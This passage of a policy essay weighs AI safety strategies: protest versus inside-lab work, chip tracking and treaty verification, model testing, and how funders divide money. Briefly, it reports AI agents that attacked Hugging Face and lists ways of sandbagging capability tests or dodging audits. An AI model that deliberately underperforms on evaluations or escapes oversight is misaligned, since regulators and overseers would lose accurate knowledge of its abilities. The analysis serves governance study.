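Elmore argued for public campaigning in 2023, saying that AI safety relied too much on the "inside game" of working within the institutions one wants to change. She had come from the animal welfare movement, where she saw the inside game and the "outside game" of public pressure help each other. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies but also holds protests, and companies know that more radical activists may break into their farms and film the animals. This makes a modest agreement look better to them. Elmore thought protests could do the same for AI. Companies might welcome independent evaluators if that relieved public pressure, and voluntary commitments would be easier to win if they improved a company's image.

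Moderates had told her that her campaign would make AI companies stop cooperating and disrupt careful diplomacy in Washington. She replied that animal advocates seldom worry about this, and that radical vegans seem to make it easier for reasonable ones to get meetings. She had seen this herself but offered no data. Her prediction about evaluators has partly come true, since Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them. But they agreed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it is hard to say how much protesters influenced the companies' decision.

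Elmore worried more about politics. She wrote that if Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, "pause AI" would become a tribal slogan overnight and his opponents might start to favour speeding up AI development. She thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever campaigners did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection.

PauseAI argues instead that radicals help moderates by mobilizing voters. Its leaders describe a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it and does nothing, because no constituent has ever written to her about AI while industry lobbyists write constantly. They say they met a real example in Brussels in February 2026, when the Belgian Green Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. She may have meant it, but such a request is also a polite way for a politician to decline.

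PauseAI thinks that organised voters would help any serious safety policy, including ones well short of a pause. It describes the pause as a means to an end and says it would back a better one if it appeared. But it thinks a movement needs a single clear demand, and that nobody will march for a hedged list of policies. In its view, policy organisations can then write the details.

The contrast effect helps moderates when the public sees them as separate from the radicals, but moderates gain a constituency when politicians expect the radicals' supporters to reward a moderate law too. PauseAI draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians respond to movements that appear worthy, united, numerous and committed. A think tank that publicly distances itself from the marchers may look more reasonable, but it loses some of its ability to claim them as supporters.

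A legislator who passes a moderate law could also find the marchers still angry. Whether organised voters help moderates therefore depends on what those voters would accept. PauseAI has not tested this by mobilising supporters behind a milder bill with a real chance of passing.

### Work that looks good

In the same 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued that public pressure would do more harm than good and favored a conditional pause. Regulators would make a company stop once standard tests showed that its models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and surviving without human help. The company could continue only after showing that the risk was under control. The researcher expected less opposition to this than to an immediate ban because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. Safety researchers would also have more capable models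 to study by the time the pause began.

The researcher did not expect a mass movement to ask for anything so complicated, and feared that public pressure could lead companies to replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. A company under such pressure has to satisfy the public, which can't easily judge alignment research because the best of it is technical and hard to explain. The researcher believed that the best alignment work happens inside the labs, and said that this risk alone was enough to decide against public campaigning.

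Governments might do the same. The researcher gave bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power as examples from environmentalism. In a hypothetical case, the public turns against a common method of training models on human ratings. Legislators then restrict it so heavily that companies turn to AI that improves itself, which the researcher considered much worse. Controversy could also stop legislators from passing rules they would otherwise have agreed on quietly.

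The researcher conceded that public pressure gets things done, and called this a huge advantage. In some movements, campaigners have applied pressure and experts have used it to get a sensible policy. But the researcher thought this works only when the sensible policy is fairly clear, and that in alignment it is not.

Later events have weakened the argument that companies are better left alone. The researcher took OpenAI's promise of a large alignment programme, Superalignment, as a sign that the company cared about safety, but OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Anthropic also abandoned its promise to pause, which was the closest any company had come to a voluntary conditional pause. The researcher wanted regulation, though, so neither episode shows that a conditional pause would fail.

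It is too early to judge the prediction about public relations. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety work in late 2026 takes many more resources than a press release. It is not clear from outside whether the engineers are doing the obscure work that the researcher valued or work that is easier to show to a worried public.

The researcher also shared Alexander's worry about penalising the most safety-conscious labs. Early protests had targeted those labs, and the researcher was glad to see a protest against Meta. Protesters have since returned to Anthropic at least twice.

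### Why some people ask for little

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research nonprofit Redwood Research, works on measures that AI companies might adopt even if they were willing to spend very little on safety. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* he calls people like himself moderates, and those who want costly restrictions, such as PauseAI and MIRI, radicals. He argues that his work keeps him better informed because he has to persuade staff at AI companies, who know the subject and will notice a flimsy argument, whereas campaigners mostly address people who know little about AI and whose attention is hard to get. He says he can also be provocative in private and need not seem more confident than he is. He thinks many radicals become careless and repeat slogans.

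Shlegeris does not claim that this makes moderates right. He is excited about many radical projects, and says he leaves them to others largely because he is better at detailed technical argument. He works outside the companies and thinks working there puts employees' judgement at considerable risk. In his view, radicals and moderates can specialise without harming each other, as long as the moderates' contacts at the labs don't hold the radicals' actions against them.

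Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, objected in the comments that people who work as moderates end up believing whatever sounds moderate. He cited estimates by researchers around Open Philanthropy in 2021, which put AGI's arrival around 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He accepted another commenter's correction that he had misdescribed one of the reports but stood by his general point. Others replied that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods, as voters do when they dislike every party and vote for the least bad one.

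Leahy and Gabe's complaint about people who hide such beliefs does not apply to Shlegeris, who has publicly described the companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". But a legislator who saw only his list of affordable measures would not guess that he holds this view.

### When the moderates harm the radicals

In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen argues that the radical flank effect can also work in reverse, with a new moderate position making an existing one look extreme. In his story, explorers are in a cave where stones have begun to fall. Some want to go deeper for treasure and some want to leave at once. When moderates suggest putting on helmets and carrying on carefully, the people who want to leave start to look like alarmists. Then a big rock falls, which might have convinced everyone to turn back, but instead the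 moderates finally persuade the reckless explorers to wear helmets.

Some experimental evidence suggests that moderates can reduce support for radicals. In the American study by Dasch and colleagues, support for a violent group was 1.91 when its partner was peaceful and 2.70 when its partner was also violent (d = 0.54). In the British study, the loss of support was too small to distinguish from chance. But the radicals in these studies used violence and made the same demands as the moderates, so the result may not apply to peaceful campaigners who demand more than moderates do.

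Leahy and Gabe had made a similar complaint about the labs' scaling policies. Whether a compromise of this kind does harm depends on how much protection it provides. Suppose a moderate law would halve the chance of a later halt, from 10% to 5%, because politicians would feel they had dealt with the problem. Someone like Alexander might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% with neither the law nor a halt, 22% with only the law and 5% with a halt. The law would then lower the overall risk from 23% to about 21%. Someone closer to MIRI's view might put those chances at 95%, 94% and 20%, in which case the same law would raise the overall risk from 87.5% to about 90%.

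So the two can agree about everything that happens in a legislature and still disagree about whether to help the bill pass. If a radical flank effect turned anxiety about extinction into votes for a law the pessimist thought inadequate, the pessimist would consider that a failure, even if moderates called it a success.

The pessimist's conclusion depends on the law making a halt less likely. PauseAI assumes the reverse, that success on smaller measures builds the support a treaty needs. California provides a weak test. Demand for a halt did not fade after the state adopted SB 53 in September 2025. As of mid-2026, PauseAI's largest protest had drawn about 300 people, and hundreds marched again in London that November. But SB 53 is a light law that few people outside the industry have heard of, and alarming incidents in 2026 would probably have brought out marchers anyway. A federal law with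 a prominent signing ceremony could do much more to persuade the public that somebody had dealt with the danger.

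## Which work serves several strategies at once?

The best candidates for work that serves several strategies are chip tracking, independent testing of models, and better security at the labs. Nobody could enforce a halt without knowing where the AI chips are, for example, so a law that made exporters track them would be useful to halt advocates. Supporters of the lead strategy could back the same law to stop smuggling. Even a pessimist might accept a mild safety law, despite the risk of complacency, if it created something a halt would need.

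### Tracking chips to stop smuggling

In May 2025 eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers verify the location of exported AI chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The US government could then check, for example, whether chips shipped to Malaysia are still there. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose consent they needed, gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

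The Act doesn't necessarily require location tracking. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds, any one of which would be enough: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips themselves. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that the March version did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and that it let the department waive some of the rules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on legal training, which Rehman lacks: the audits are "periodic" when they should be random. A data centre that knows when the auditors are coming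 can hide violations first, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

The government would learn much more from location signals. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying its answer, but can make it look nearer only if another machine answers in its place. To prevent that, the chip has to prove its identity cryptographically.

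The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the House's China hawks are both pushing for the Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which Nvidia belongs to, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. The Action Fund says working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100 chips.

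Nvidia has also acted without waiting for Congress. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which NVIDIA (2026) presented as a way to manage and optimise large numbers of processors, collects data from each chip and can estimate its location. The software was optional at first. In November 2026 Nvidia made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it said that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the software so that American export officials could check their hardware. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia adapted a management tool for enforcement in about a year,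 which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to adapt it for another purpose.

### Why a treaty would need different tools

The Act tracks chips that leave the United States. A treaty to pace or halt AI would depend mostly on tracking chips that stay, because American labs do most of their training at home. Chinese inspectors would learn almost nothing about OpenAI from the Act's records, which would also leave out the chips that China makes for itself. A treaty register would have to include both the chips that stay in the United States and the Chinese-made ones.

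Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that a chip's location does not even show who is renting it. Barnett and Scher look for the simplest evidence that a large data centre is not training a forbidden model, and suggest measuring its power use or restricting the connections between its chips. Training a frontier model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can run a model to answer users' questions. Slow links between small groups of chips would therefore prevent most training without affecting ordinary use, although better methods of training across scattered chips would make this restriction less effective.

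The most serious objection is that China may not accept inspections that rely on chip tracking Washington built to contain it. Chinese officials who already distrust the chip controls would have good reason to distrust the tracking too. Reuters reported that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The Act is in the same package as a bill to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, an American company, for use in American audits.

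Nvidia has tried to reassure customers about its monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the software cannot disable a chip, and that customers install it themselves and can read its code. These assurances cover the current version, but they would not satisfy a Chinese official who worries about the next update or a flaw hidden in the chip.

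Cold War rivals have accepted inspection tools that they helped design or could examine. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear limits. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own.

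In joint design, either side might slip in a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They also mention proposals for devices that work separately from the AI chip, so that it would matter less who made the chip.

American export tracking will probably not become treaty inspection, but it could make treaty inspection easier to build. Engineers will learn how accurate the location checks are and how often operators lose track of chips, and the government will have records of where exported chips went. China would still have to be willing to help build the inspection system.

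### Testing models for a lab, a regulator and a treaty

Labs, regulators and treaty bodies all need to know what AI models can do, and some evaluators who could tell them are already at work. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, and the US government's CAISI tests Chinese models as well as American ones.

A test that is good enough for a lab may not be good enough for a regulator, because the company's incentives change. A company testing its model for its own information wants to find the most the model can do, but if a high score would trigger a legal limit, the company is better off with a low one. Barnett and Scher list ways to get a low score, such as making little effort, giving testers a weaker version, leaving out results, or training the model to forget the relevant skill. A regulator would need an audit trail showing that the model it tested is the one the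 company uses. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on "verifiable audits", whose reported results other people can confirm.

A treaty body would need all of that and would also have to know that there isn't a second, untested model in another building. Testing the first model can't show this, so the treaty body would have to rely on monitoring chips. Model testing and chip monitoring are therefore more useful together than separately.

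Rivals would also find it hard to share the tests that matter most. To learn whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so can improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt and was later added to the built-in instructions of some reasoning models. A rival could also use a precise test of a dangerous ability as a target when developing that ability. General testing software is much safer to share, and a network of government AI safety institutes has already run a joint exercise with software from Britain and Singapore.

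Testing helps the lead strategy and halt advocacy more directly by measuring the gap between countries. CAISI estimates that Chinese models are six to eight months behind, which tells supporters of the lead strategy how large the lead is and halt advocates roughly how long the United States could stop on its own before China caught up. Barnett and Scher suggest that Washington might halt first if its lead were large enough, to show that it was serious and to gain time to negotiate. If the lead were small, the two countries would have to stop together. Six to eight months is a short time to negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify it.

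### Locking up the models

Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would get the result of an enormous training run without needing the chips. Better security at the labs therefore protects the American lead. It also makes a halt easier to enforce, since a thief could keep improving the model outside the agreement, and every additional group with a frontier model would also have to stop. Barnett and Scher worry at least as much about stolen training methods. A method that cuts the number of chips a dangerous project needs forces inspectors to watch smaller data centres.

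In 2025 Barnett and Scher judged that the labs fell far short of the security needed to keep out a hostile state. California's SB 53 has since required developers to describe their security, but that doesn't ensure that the security is good. For security to support a halt, each side would need some assurance that the other's labs were secure, without learning how. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on common standards while keeping their own defences secret, as countries already do for cryptographic equipment. They also think outside inspectors might check compliance, as nuclear inspectors do.

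But security can also make a halt harder to verify. If American labs moved their work into sealed sites to keep out Chinese spies, China would lose much of its evidence about whether the labs had stopped. Barnett and Scher list it as an open question whether some security is harmful for this reason. They are interested in agreements against secret or hardened projects, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. If secrecy is harmful in this way, it would help to agree on inspections before the labs move into sealed sites.

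Security at American labs also does nothing about models that companies release for anyone to download, as most Chinese developers do. Releasing a dangerous model this way is worse for a halt than having one stolen.

### Which early moves keep options open?

Barnett and Scher describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, governments agree on a halt. In the "US National Project", the US government runs the ambitious version of the lead strategy. "Light-Touch" is close to today's arrangement, with private companies in charge and few rules. In "Threat of Sabotage", the United States and China each keep the other's AI weak by threatening to disrupt its projects, with anything from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. The ratings in the table are Barnett and Scher's own judgements.

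| Scenario | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war | What might turn it into a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | |
| US National Project | High | High | Its leaders see the danger, give up the race and persuade other countries to stop |
| Light-Touch | High | Medium | A frightening accident, with monitoring already in place |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | High | Monitoring for deterrence grows into agreed inspection |

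They advise a government still in the Light-Touch world to start with steps that need no agreement about extinction, such as export controls and rules that make companies report on their work. They also suggest that if the great powers began tracking all AI chips now, it would be much harder to build a secret data centre later. Tracking is a good step to take early because a country can stop at any time but may never find the chips it failed to track. Fleet Intelligence can help a little with the existing stock because it runs on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but only the two newer generations provide cryptographic proof of identity.

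Some moves are hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, or make researchers forget a published method. Chip factories are a less clear case. Export controls keep chips in fewer places for now, which would help a future halt, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips. Once China can make them in quantity, the US can no longer control the supply.

A national project would put most of the dangerous work in a few places under one government, which would make a halt easier. But Barnett and Scher point out that the people in charge might have to give up their power to stop the project. According to an earlier analysis, a race would also destroy the trust needed for cooperation. Both obstacles would get worse as the project got closer to success. A halt would be easier to reach from a Threat of Sabotage regime. If countries let each other monitor their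 data centres to make the threats credible, they would already have part of an inspection system, but the same information would show each of them exactly where to strike if the agreement failed.

Barnett and Scher want to preserve the option to halt, but doing so would weaken another option. Chip registers and bans on secret projects would make it harder for the United States to race ahead unobserved, which is a loss to anyone who thinks it may have to race. The halt and lead strategies agree on the first steps but disagree once chip tracking applies to both countries. A supporter of the lead strategy can back chip tracking abroad, as Congress is doing, and still refuse to let Chinese inspectors count the chips in Texas.

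### What rivals can study together

Some of the missing tools require research, and rivals might do some of that research together. Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks of such cooperation. It might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help one side catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to plant a backdoor. Safety research can carry these risks too. For instance, training models on human ratings makes them safer and also more useful.

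They apply these tests to four kinds of work and find that verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually means confirming a claim that one side has already made, such as how much computing a training run used, so it reveals little new about building AI, though inspectors might notice how a data centre is protected. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, and the main danger is that governments will use the process of writing them to favour their own companies. A shared computing cluster, by contrast, could train dangerous models as easily as it could support safety research.

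This is encouraging for treaty supporters, because verification is what a treaty most lacks. However, the paper's conclusions rest on reasoning about risks, and it does not measure the benefits or examine how past joint projects on AI safety turned out. It does show that there is existing collaboration to build on. China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

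The two governments plan to start with the testing of advanced models, but Bucknall and colleagues think tests of dangerous abilities are among the things rivals should be most careful about sharing. A common definition of an "AI incident", which the researchers suggested in 2025, would be an easier subject, and the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing still needs one.

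## How do funders divide money among conflicting strategies?

Verification research, protest marches and independent investigations of AI companies earn little money, so most of this work depends on donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it has given away $7 billion so far, mostly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has thought harder than most donors about how to divide money among conflicting beliefs, but it developed its method to choose between causes such as malaria and factory farming, where a grant to one doesn't harm the other.

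### Malaria nets and hens

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation and later ran it, named the method. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Its clearest example compares charities for people with charities for animals. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages on egg farms spared more than 200 hens per dollar. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's would conclude that the hen campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks that hens don't suffer in any way that matters would conclude that the campaigns do no good.

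The simplest response is to calculate each option's expected value and give all the money to the highest. If there is even a 1% chance that hens matter that much, the campaigns come out far ahead. Karnofsky took this argument seriously. He saw no reason for a foundation to avoid risk for its own sake, because a foundation that backs a useless cause has only failed to do good, whereas an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt.

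Karnofsky still preferred to put substantial money behind every worldview he found highly plausible, which he called worldview diversification. The case for it depends on the funder being so uncertain that it could imagine any of the worldviews looking best after more thought, and on returns diminishing steeply. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, once the best opportunities were funded, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

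Under those conditions, spreading the money can do more expected good than putting it all into the best worldview. Suppose a foundation could back ten worldviews, and an ordinary budget does five units of good in the best one and one unit in each of the others. Dividing the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units. If ten times the budget does only twice as much good, putting everything into the best worldview achieves 5 × 2 = 10. Karnofsky then supposed that the foundation had made mistakes, so that one of the ten, though nobody knew which, was really worth 1,000 units and another was worth nothing. A foundation that spread its money would be sure of the 1,000 units, while one that backed a single worldview would have about a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one.

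He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They would probably decide that whoever ended up with most of the money should give some to the causes the others cared about. The rich person would give up about half of what they could have done for their own cause, but everyone else would be far better off than with nothing.

### What changes when the grants conflict

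None of these arguments accounts for grants that damage each other. Funding campaigns to free hens from cages does not make malaria nets less effective. In Karnofsky's example of a mistake, the worst outcome was that some of the money did nothing. But a halt campaign that drove cautious people out of the labs would harm the research that the same funder was paying for with those labs. In the example with ten worldviews, spreading the money becomes the worse choice once conflicts between the grants destroy more than 4 of the 14 units, or about 29%.

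The agreement between people with different values would change too. A halt campaigner and a supporter of the lead strategy would be reluctant to promise each other a share of their future wealth, because each would expect the other to spend it on opposing their strategy. They would do better to promise money for something both wanted, such as chip tracking.

Coefficient Giving now gives most weight to a philosophical argument. Its more recent statement, *Worldview Diversification*, holds that worldviews are often "incommensurable", meaning that no shared scale exists for comparing them. Evidence can't settle how much a hen matters, for example. The AI strategies, however, disagree mostly about facts, such as how hard alignment is and whether Beijing would keep a promise. A halt campaigner and a safety researcher at a lab both want humanity to survive, so a funder can't easily justify backing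 both on the grounds that nobody can compare them. The democratic lead strategy is a partial exception, since some of its supporters care nearly as much about who ends up in power as about whether humans stay in control.

The practical arguments apply better to AI. Karnofsky thought working in many causes gave a foundation "option value", because it would already have staff and contacts if its views changed. A funder that knows the few people who work on treaty verification could increase its grants quickly if the United States and China started negotiating limits.

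### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Four worldviews guide Coefficient Giving. They focus on measurable gains in health and income, usually for very poor people; global catastrophic risks; scientific and technological progress; and animals. AI safety, including all four strategies for achieving it, falls under catastrophic risks. Worldview diversification can therefore help the foundation decide how much to spend on AI and how much on animals, but it doesn't help its AI staff choose between a halt campaign and a think tank that wants democracies to stay ahead of China.

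According to Karnofsky, the foundation's staff in 2016 usually approved a grant if they understood the case for it and it looked strong by the standards of its own cause. They kept adding money to a cause until returns fell sharply or the money would clearly do more elsewhere. A grantmaker who works this way can judge whether a protest group and a think tank are each good at what they do without ever asking how a grant to one affects the other. The foundation is much larger now and may have changed how it works.

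Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance asks for research that would improve the field's "strategic clarity" or work out the pros and cons of different policies, and it does not favour a particular strategy. In an earlier version, Open Philanthropy was open to projects inside companies but expected to fund them only rarely, for logistical reasons.

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. Its spending on all causes in 2025 was just over $1 billion (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so about a third went to this AI work.

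In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year would probably pay for the best opportunities in a field like AI risk. The field is far bigger now, so his figure is surely out of date. But his reasoning still implies that an extra million dollars does more in parts of the field that have received very little, unless the work there harms the rest of the field.

### One funder on both sides

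The foundation has backed strategies that now conflict. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. It said it expected the OpenAI grant to be useful mainly because of the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and less because of the research it would fund. MIRI then did mathematical research, and the two grants did not obviously conflict. MIRI now wants governments to stop companies like OpenAI from building more capable models. A funder that checks for conflicts when making grants can still end up having funded both sides, because the people it funds can change their minds.

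Its grants on China conflict more directly. Open Philanthropy funded think tanks and fellowships whose people helped to shape the American chip controls. It also supported the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI risks. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*, lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 "to support its work on AI policy", in the same focus area as the foundation's other work on AI risk. The record doesn't mention that the foundation's support for people who worked on chip controls might make the forum's Chinese guests more suspicious. There may be a good reason to fund both, since chip controls might give the United States something to trade, but the short record doesn't include one.

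Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest example of an individual donor backing conflicting strategies. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and in 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a pause. He told an interviewer that year that he was not sure Anthropic, or anybody else, should be working on something so dangerous. He has also funded much of the independent AI safety field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

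### Letting several judges spend

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with disagreement using an unusual algorithm, the "S-process", which has distributed more than $100 million, including grants by other funders that use it. The newest of these is Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka of LessWrong started in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) describes how it uses the S-process. Habryka expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the donors.

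Evaluators rank the applicants by priority. Each donor then decides which evaluators to trust, and with what proportion of the money. If several donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. A donor with $10 million in the round would pay twice as much towards a project as one with $5 million.

This lets a strategy that only a minority favors receive money. Suppose a donor puts $7 million behind an evaluator who ranks a research group that works with the labs first and a halt campaign last, and $3 million behind an evaluator who ranks them the other way round. If each share goes to groups in the order its evaluator ranked them, the halt campaign could receive up to $3 million. A committee split in the same proportions and deciding by majority vote would give it nothing.

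Rankings work poorly when projects conflict. A ranking shows which project an evaluator prefers, but it can't show that the evaluator thinks either project is worth funding alone and funding both would be a waste. The evaluators can discuss this among themselves, but a donor who spreads trust widely will tend to fund both.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, relied on the judgement of a small team, most of whom ran organisations or did research and made grants in their spare time. It made more than 820 grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and about $43,000 on average, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much in August 2026 as the fund did in its lifetime. The managers are directing up to three-quarters of the fund's remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest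 is start-up money for the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund expects to make grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to new projects, and will support advocacy among other kinds of work, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns. In 2017 it published Krakovna's argument for funding research based on many different assumptions, and in 2023 it organised the letter that called for a pause. Much of its money came from Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its campaigning makes it a natural supporter of halt advocates, but it would find it hard to convince a lab's safety team that it was neutral.

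### How much goes to each strategy?

Funders sort their grants by type of work, such as technical research or policy, not by strategy. They also keep some grants private. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which collects figures for many funders, uses only Coefficient Giving's public grants because its compiler doesn't know the total for the private ones. The table therefore gives examples that are large or easy to classify, not totals.

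| Strategy | Money that can be identified | Why the sorting is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Halt advocacy | PauseAI: about $600,000 since 2023 | Leaves out other campaigners and MIRI, which spends several million dollars a year |
| Inside-lab work | Redwood Research: $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 | Redwood is independent, though labs are the main users of its research |
| Lead strategy | No separate figure | Think tanks work on chip controls alongside many other subjects |
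| Treaty strategy | Safe AI Forum: $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy | The grants predate the foundation's change of name and may be older than 2024 |
| Could serve several | Coefficient Giving: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Covers technical research, security and fieldbuilding, probably including the Redwood grant |

The gap at the top of the table is too large for sorting errors to explain. One grant to Redwood was worth about 60 times what PauseAI has reported for more than three years. Even if MIRI's entire budget counted as halt advocacy, the total for halt advocacy would be far below what a single funder spends on technical work.

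But grants are a poor guide to total spending on each strategy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their own safety staff, and governments and chip companies' rivals in Washington can argue for beating China without charitable funding. Halt campaigners and organisers of unofficial talks with Chinese scientists have few other sources of money, so funders' choices matter much more to them.

Redwood's work also shows how hard it is to sort work by strategy. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked Redwood and METR to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. This was work inside a lab, but the resulting report alarmed the public and gave campaigners some of their best evidence. Alexander Berger,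 who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that "you don't necessarily want [companies] regulating themselves."

### Why halt campaigners get so little

Halt campaigners complain that large funders avoid them. The figures are consistent with this, but funders could have several reasons for avoiding them. Some think a halt is a bad idea or impossible. Others think a protest movement could harm the groups they already support.

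A funder can also agree with campaigners and still find it hard to give them money. American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and *Closing the LTFF* describes how this affects a grantmaker. The manager who wrote it says many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward or risked the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. They included grants to individuals and to work close to policy and advocacy. These took far more time than the others, and he found himself narrowing what he would consider to fit what the centre could handle. He thinks this was a reasonable trade for the centre to make.

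Nobody told him to turn down campaigners, and he doesn't say that he turned down any particular one. But if a fund willing to back odd projects moved away from advocacy for these reasons, a foundation with far more to lose might move further. Lightcone Commons can fund American nonprofits that are free to lobby, as well as individuals and groups abroad. Its first rounds will better test whether the obstacle was legal. If PauseAI and similar groups still receive little, the more likely explanation is that the evaluators disagree with them.

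Small size is also an obstacle, because many large foundations rarely make grants of $25,000, which new organisations often need to get started. This is partly why a big funder may find, three years later, that a movement has no organisation able to spend a million dollars.

### Donors who own the labs

A much larger source of money is coming. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) notes that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when she wrote in May, and that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic has also offered to match its employees' donations on generous terms. Ransohoff put the total at about $370 billion. If the donors gave away a tenth of it, American charities would receive about $37 billion more each year, which Berger compared to four or five Gates Foundations.

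That figure is very uncertain. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that after earlier waves of wealth, rich Americans still gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns to persuade them to give more. At that rate, donations from the same fortune would be around $4 billion to $6 billion a year. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* expresses doubt that everybody will keep promises they made before their companies went public. Some may also put the money in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction and let the donor wait years before choosing a charity. But if a tenth of even the lowest estimate went to AI safety, it would exceed what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

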